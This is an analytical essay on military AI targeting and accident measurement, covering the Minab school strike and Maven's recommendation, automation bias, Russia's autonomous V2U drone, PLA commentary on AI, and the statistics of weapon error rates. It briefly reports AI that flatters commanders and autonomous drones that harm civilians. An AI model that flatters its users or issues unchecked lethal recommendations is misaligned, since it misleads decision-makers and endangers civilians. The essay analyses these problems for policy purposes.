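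The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school's site had once been part of the base. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, a person familiar with the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, as Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. It ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack next door, so, as in Belgrade, a more accurate weapon would not have spared the building.

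Several checks could have caught the error:

- **Warnings about old data.** The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to verify the intelligence again. Senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", and the sources said this contributed directly to the strike.
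- **A note about the school.** The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes a note identifying the site as a school, which the military missed.
- **An ally's information.** Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had checked this target with the Israeli military.
- **Civilian-harm specialists.** EconoTimes summarizes an October investigation by Bloomberg, which reported that these specialists did not assess the site and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

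These accounts rely mostly on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame. But if the first two are right, Minab was a different failure from Belgrade, where reviewers in 1999 kept finding the same false information wherever they looked. Before the 2026 strike, the military's own systems held a warning and a correct description, but nobody was required to address either. A rule that blocked any target with old data until someone had examined a recent image would probably have prevented the strike.

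The effect of the staff cuts is harder to assess. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, so some may date from when the civilian-harm program still had most of its staff. A full staff would have had a better chance of catching the error, but only if someone had asked them to review this site and senior officials had been willing to wait.

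### What AI contributed

Soon after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear but describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general and former Central Command leader, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

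These accounts can all be true. People failed to update a record, the software used it to recommend a target, and other people approved the recommendation. The record would still have been false without Maven, and the reviewers in 1999 missed a similar error without any AI. But Bloomberg also reported that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The best argument that the software made the strike more likely is that people might have spent some of those hours looking at a picture of the site.

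The reports also complicate the usual account of automation bias. If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are both right, officials trusted a computer's recommendation but ignored a computer's warning about the data behind it. Training them to be more sceptical of software would have helped with the first mistake but might have made the second worse. They needed a procedure that gave the warning more weight than the recommendation.

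By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want software to compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This is a good idea, because errors in a military database don't carry over to a public map. But it would add to the alerts officials must answer. If the software flagged 5 percent of 5,000 targets a day and each alert took half an hour to resolve, the work would require about 16 full-time staff. Checking only the targets chosen for attack would require far fewer people.

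There is little evidence so far that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the technology arrived, but AI may not have caused the rise, because President Trump loosened the targeting rules in the same period.

### Accident or misuse?

On the preliminary American account, the Minab strike was an accident, because the military meant to hit a naval base. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, which would make the strike misuse. *UN Report* (Anzalone 2026), published by the antiwar outlet Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission said that the United States had acted wilfully, by which it meant recklessly,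 so it did not need to find that anyone knew children were inside.

The Trump administration rejected the report and accused the Human Rights Council of bias. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The decision to bypass the alerts probably matters most. If officials knew that the data were years old and attacked anyway, the case is better described as misuse, and poor training explains little of it. If the alerts were so common that staff dismissed them by habit, the case looks more like practical drift.

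An explosion on September 1 killed five civilians at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. A letter published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Navy aircraft had aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one had missed. The Pentagon has not acknowledged responsibility. If the report is right, better maps would not have prevented the miss, though a more cautious planner might have chosen a different time or weapon.

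### The inquiry and the September hearing

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need for further investigation. In October, however, International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

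Central Command's new procedures suggest that the military has learned something from the case. But outsiders cannot check whether the changes address the causes, and allies that buy similar software cannot learn from the mistake. The delay also leaves open the most useful question, how many of the other 13,000 targets were based on equally old data.

On September 16, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while leaving a person formally responsible for it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted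 that someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm.

This was expert opinion, but the arithmetic for Maven supports it. Mysyshyn also said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Minab seems to have been worse in one respect, because the information was available. A useful test of human control would therefore count how often reviewers reject a recommendation and how often they catch false targets deliberately planted in the list.

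### Little evidence about loss of control

None of these wars has produced a well-documented case of a weapon that selected the wrong target itself, attacked it and could not be stopped. Lavender, Gospel and Maven produced recommendations, and people launched the weapons. Early accounts suggest that a fighter pilot was responsible for the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait. At Kuhestak, a bomb reportedly missed its target and hit a wedding. The crew did not intend this and could not stop it, but bombs have always been able to miss, and software had not selected the wedding as a target.

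The nearest cases are Ukrainian drones that lose their communication links. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. A drone that finishes its attack alone, like a cruise missile, will continue to the target it was given even if that target was the wrong one. This is a serious problem, but it begins with a person's choice of target.

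The lack of cases is only weak evidence that loss of control is rare. Few weapons in these wars searched for their own targets, so it had few chances to happen. Failures would also be hard to spot. If one in every 10,000 Ukrainian drones attacked its own side, that would be almost one a day, and most would leave only wreckage that looked like the result of jamming, pilot error or a Russian attack. Someone would have to recover the drone's flight data to tell these causes apart, and a unit under fire has little reason to look for it.

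## Comparing militaries with incomplete accident records

If Ukraine recovered the flight data from every drone that hit its own side, it would learn how often its drones fail. It would still need records from several militaries to learn whether a better-prepared military would have fewer failures.

A proper test might follow twenty armies that buy the same loitering munition. Researchers would score each army's doctrine, training, staffing and testing before the first delivery, so that hindsight couldn't influence the scores. Over the next five years, they would count the wrong targets each army hit and divide by its launches. They would check whether the scores predicted these accident rates better than simpler facts did, such as whether the army was at war.

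Nobody appears to have run such a test, though parts of the data exist.

| What the test needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity scores from before fielding | American audits of staffing, training and testing | Similar audits of other militaries |
| A count of accidents | American crash records, and outsiders' counts for some wars | Mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons, and near misses |
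| Exposure to risk | Flight hours for American drones, and rough launch totals for some Russian and Ukrainian weapons | Engagements, or hours spent searching for targets |
| Variation between militaries | Roughly 40 militaries with autonomous weapons, at least five of them with Patriots | Matching records from more than one of them |

### Similar weapons, different results

Political scientists have studied a related question in more depth: why some militaries fight better than others with similar equipment. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) asked how the American-led coalition of 1991 beat Iraq while losing only 240 of its 795,000 troops. Two comparisons count against the usual explanation, technology. US Marines in 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the Army did in modern M1A1s, even though the Marines also fought Iraqi heavy divisions. And in mock battles in the Mojave Desert, a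 training force that simulates the Soviet-made T-72 tanks used by Iraq's Republican Guard almost always beats American units in M1A1s.

Biddle does not think skill alone explains the result either, because Israel arguably had as large an advantage in skill in 1967 and lost troops at more than ten times the rate. He argues that technology made mistakes more damaging. Iraqi crews parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which revealed their positions and could not stop a shell. This would have hurt them against older weapons, but it was disastrous against thermal sights and guns that could kill at 3,000 meters. One critic replied that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own.

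Biddle did not study accidents, but if skill and technology interact in them too, the number of accidents that poor training adds depends on the weapon. Suppose poor training triples the rate at which a munition hits the wrong target. It would then add two errors per 1,000 launches for a munition that otherwise errs once in 1,000, and 20 for one that otherwise errs once in 100. A test on a single weapon would therefore be weak evidence of how much training matters for others.

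Biddle measures combat losses, so his evidence is about effectiveness, not safety. A military can be effective without being safe. In the tank battle of 73 Easting, American troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armored vehicles and lost two of their own, one to Iraqi fire and one to friendly fire. About 85 percent of the American shots hit, and gunners that accurate will also usually destroy a friendly vehicle they mistake for an enemy one.

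Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that rulers who fear a coup hold back capable officers, restrict exercises, centralize command and stop units from sharing information, because an army that fights well is also good at seizing power. Talmadge judges the risk of a coup beforehand, from the strength of a country's political institutions and its history of civil-military conflict. An accident study could use the same indicators, since neither depends on accident records. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, and shows that these practices can also differ between units of one army. Comparing such units would hold the government, and often the weapon, constant.

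This work also measures battlefield effectiveness. Some of it should apply to safety, since operators who rarely train will be unprepared and an army that blocks information will not hear about near misses. But centralized command, which makes an army slow, can also stop a mistaken shot because units have to ask headquarters before firing. The US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire in 2003 for this reason. A capacity score designed to predict victories might therefore count centralized command as a weakness even where it improves safety.

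In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that building military drones requires specialized laboratories, test facilities and experience, and that using them requires organizational and infrastructural support. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were exaggerated. The war in Ukraine has made that conclusion hard to maintain for cheap drones, but their argument still matters for expensive ones. If the least capable militaries never field a system, they never have accidents with it, so comparing only the militaries that use it will understate how much capacity matters.

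### What Chinese military writers admit

No outside auditor can inspect China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), but its official newspaper, PLA Daily, prints complaints about it. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) describes a May complaint that some units had not studied how their new equipment worked, did not trust it, or kept it locked away as "treasured assets". PLA Daily did not name the units or say how common the problem was.

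The Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* describes an April 2026 PLA Daily report about a deputy brigade commander who was testing uncrewed mine-clearing equipment among trenches and barbed wire. The manufacturer's technician, who had expected flat ground, quietly asked him to make the test easier. The officer refused and warned that lowering standards to pass a test could get soldiers killed. The story was published to teach a moral as part of an anti-corruption campaign, but there would have been little reason to print it if officers never agreed to such requests. Chinese defense experts had also worried about weak testing standards earlier in the decade, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

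*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected to the PLA. The Chinese authors said they lacked real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and that officers knew too little about AI. The Chinese authors also worried that AI would make errors so unlike human ones that users would overlook them. But Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI acting outside human control.

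PLA writers worry about both errors that the experiments with cadets tried to measure, too little trust and too much. Some units distrust their equipment, but PLA Daily has also warned that commanders may come to depend on technology and recommended training them in when to overrule AI (Defense One, 2025). In June 2026, PLA Daily called AI that flatters its users a "severe threat" to command decisions, according to the South China Morning Post.

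These complaints resemble what American auditors say about the Pentagon, but it would be a mistake to rank the two militaries by the number of complaints, because PLA Daily prints only what the leadership allows. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched roughly 57,000 of its articles on AI, command and party control. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Fabrication may have increased, or the authorities may have decided to attack it. No article connected the purge of senior officers with the quality of the data that military AI depends on, although the purge gives subordinates a reason to report good news to their superiors.

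Lim thinks false reports will do most harm to decision-support software that uses readiness and logistics records, and much less to target-recognition software trained on sensor data. False reports would also distort a test of prediction, because a researcher who scored Chinese units by their training records might give the highest scores to the units that falsified the most results. The PLA's own disciplinary rules warn against "fabricated training results".

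### Russia's self-guided drones and stray bombs

Russia may have gone further than China in using autonomous weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably sent a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, into combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts for an operator's control link, but they did find enough computing power to run target-recognition software. The drones also appeared to choose targets on their own and to fly in coordinated groups. According to CSIS, Russia keeps using and modifying the V2U even though it has caused civilian casualties.

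This is the best evidence from the war of a weapon that finds its own targets, and it makes the shortage of documented failures less reassuring. But the casualties could be accidents, if the software mistook civilians for soldiers, or misuse, if commanders sent the drones where they knew the software could not tell civilians from soldiers. There also seems to be no public count of V2U launches, and nobody can calculate a rate without one.

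Russia's organizational capacity is uneven. CSIS credits private drone schools with changing their courses quickly and passing operators' complaints to engineers. But the analyst Jack Watling writes in RUSI's *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* (2026) that, outside drone attacks, soldiers lack the training to understand orders for complicated joint maneuvers. A single national score for training would hide this difference.

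Russia may also be collecting the data needed for a good test. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that since 2025 the military has gathered drone video, strike results and each pilot's performance under a personal identifier. If it also records strikes on its own troops, it could check whether better-trained pilots make fewer of them, though outsiders are unlikely to see the results.

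The closest available figure to a public Russian accident rate is for glide bombs, which are guided but not autonomous. The Washington Times (2026) reports a British military assessment based on counts by Astra, an independent Russian news outlet. Russian aircraft accidentally dropped 165 glide bombs on Russian or occupied territory in 2024, 143 in 2025, and at least 25 in 2026 by early June. They launch 180 to 250 a day, which would total about 27,000 to 38,000 over the first five months of 2026. The recorded rate was therefore about 0.7 to 0.9 accidents per 1,000 launches.

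The assessment, which Kyiv Post (2026) published, attributes the accidents to poor procedures for arming the aircraft, aircrew mistakes, fatigue and inadequate training. These causes are plausible, but the accident numbers do not rule out faulty guidance kits. Fatigue and inadequate training also cannot explain why recorded accidents per day fell by more than half between 2025 and early 2026. Russian crews or equipment may have improved, or Astra may have learned of fewer of the accidents.

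### Why the safer military can look worse

Most of the stray bombs do not explode, according to The Moscow Times (2024). People in Belgorod hear about a bomb that explodes in the city, but one that lands in a field without exploding may never be recorded. A leaked document, probably from the city's emergency services, revealed an earlier set of cases, and Moscow did not respond to questions about it.

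Differences in recording can reverse a comparison between militaries. Suppose two armies each launch 10,000 munitions. The better one hits ten wrong targets and records nine of them. The worse one hits 30 and records six. The worse army's records show a third fewer accidents, although its true rate is three times as high. Since investigating failures is part of organizational capacity, this error will tend to hide any benefit of capacity. A study that found no benefit would therefore be weak evidence that none exists, but a benefit found despite this bias would be more convincing.

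Incomplete records can also make a capable military look safer than it is. It may be better at keeping secrets, and its statistics leave out some accidents. The American figures exclude most losses of cheap drones because these losses fall below the cost threshold, and the Army's full reports on the 2003 Patriot shootdowns are classified.

Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many accidents both missed. If an official list has 40 accidents, a journalists' list has 30, and 20 appear on both, then the journalists found half of the official cases. If they also found half of the others, there were about 60 accidents in total, ten of them on neither list. The method works only if the lists are independent. Spectacular accidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

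Near misses are harder to recover because often nobody knows that one happened. A loitering munition might lock on to a tractor, lose it behind some trees and then destroy a tank. The crew would report a success. The mistake would be recorded only in the munition's computer, so the record would be lost in the explosion unless the munition had already transmitted it. A military that wants to count such errors has to pay for a data link, or fly many of its munitions without warheads and examine which targets they selected.

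### What 300 clean engagements prove

Even a military that reports every accident may have too short a record to show that its weapons rarely fail. If a weapon attacks a wrong target once in every 100 engagements, the chance of 300 engagements in a row without such an error is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, a clean record of 300 engagements therefore only just rules out a true rate of 1 in 100. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 120, which would produce such a record about 8 percent of the time. Dividing three by the number of clean engagements gives roughly the lowest rate that a record can rule out, so certifying a drone to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean test flights.

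Real air defenses have far shorter records. American Patriots made two mistakes in 11 engagements in 2003. If the engagements were independent, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. If an ally's Patriots had fought 11 engagements without a mistake, that would not have shown that its crews were better, because at the American rate of two in 11, it would happen by luck 11 percent of the time.

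Comparing two militaries takes more data than judging one. If their true error rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, researchers need about 4,700 engagements from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, they need about 47,000 from each. Russia's glide bombs and Ukraine's drones reach such numbers within a year, but air-defense systems do not.

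Pooling records would help. If 40 militaries each contributed 300 engagements, researchers could compare 6,000 engagements from the better-prepared half with 6,000 from the rest. That would be enough to detect the difference between error rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, provided that the engagements were independent and every military counted errors the same way.

### Sharing incidents

Several countries already collect accident reports for their own use. The US Navy has done so since the 1950s, including anonymous reports of near misses. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would create a repository for failures of military AI. Countries do not seem to pool such reports with each other for autonomous weapons.

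Most proposals for international agreements on incidents involving autonomous weapons aim to prevent war, not to measure accident rates. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) suggested common standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. An article excerpted in Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* calls for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1970s agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on encounters between their navies. The 1970s agreement has a gap for uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) says this behavior would have violated the 1970s agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

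Work on the idea is at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. One participant at the resulting workshop thought that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined. *Trust by Design?* (2025) recommends protocols for incident reporting and joint verification, especially between the United States and China. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which came from a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, also lists incident sharing among measures for general-purpose AI models.

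A hotline message explaining that a drone crossed a border by mistake could calm a crisis, but it would do little to help researchers test predictions. Such messages would cover only incidents that another country had noticed, and would not include the number of flights that had gone well. Researchers would also need the number of launches, the software version and the crew's training.

Militaries have strong reasons to refuse to share accident records. An enemy that learned what made a weapon misidentify a truck could paint its own trucks to match, or trick the weapon into attacking the wrong side. Admitting a mistaken strike may expose commanders to prosecution. A government could also call a deliberate attack an accident, and its rival would have no way to check. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* argues that binding commitments between Washington and Beijing are unlikely, but that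 talks could still produce minimum technical standards for decision-support systems.

A smaller scheme among allies who use the same weapon would avoid some of these problems. They could share the details of a flaw privately, fix it, and publish only totals. Israel's warning about the Patriot's clock error is a precedent, but the US Army did not make good use of it before the attack at Dhahran. Sharing therefore helps only if the military that receives a report can act on it. The scheme would also depend on its members keeping honest records. An army whose officers inflate their training results to protect their careers would have little reliable data to contribute, even if its government had joined in good faith.
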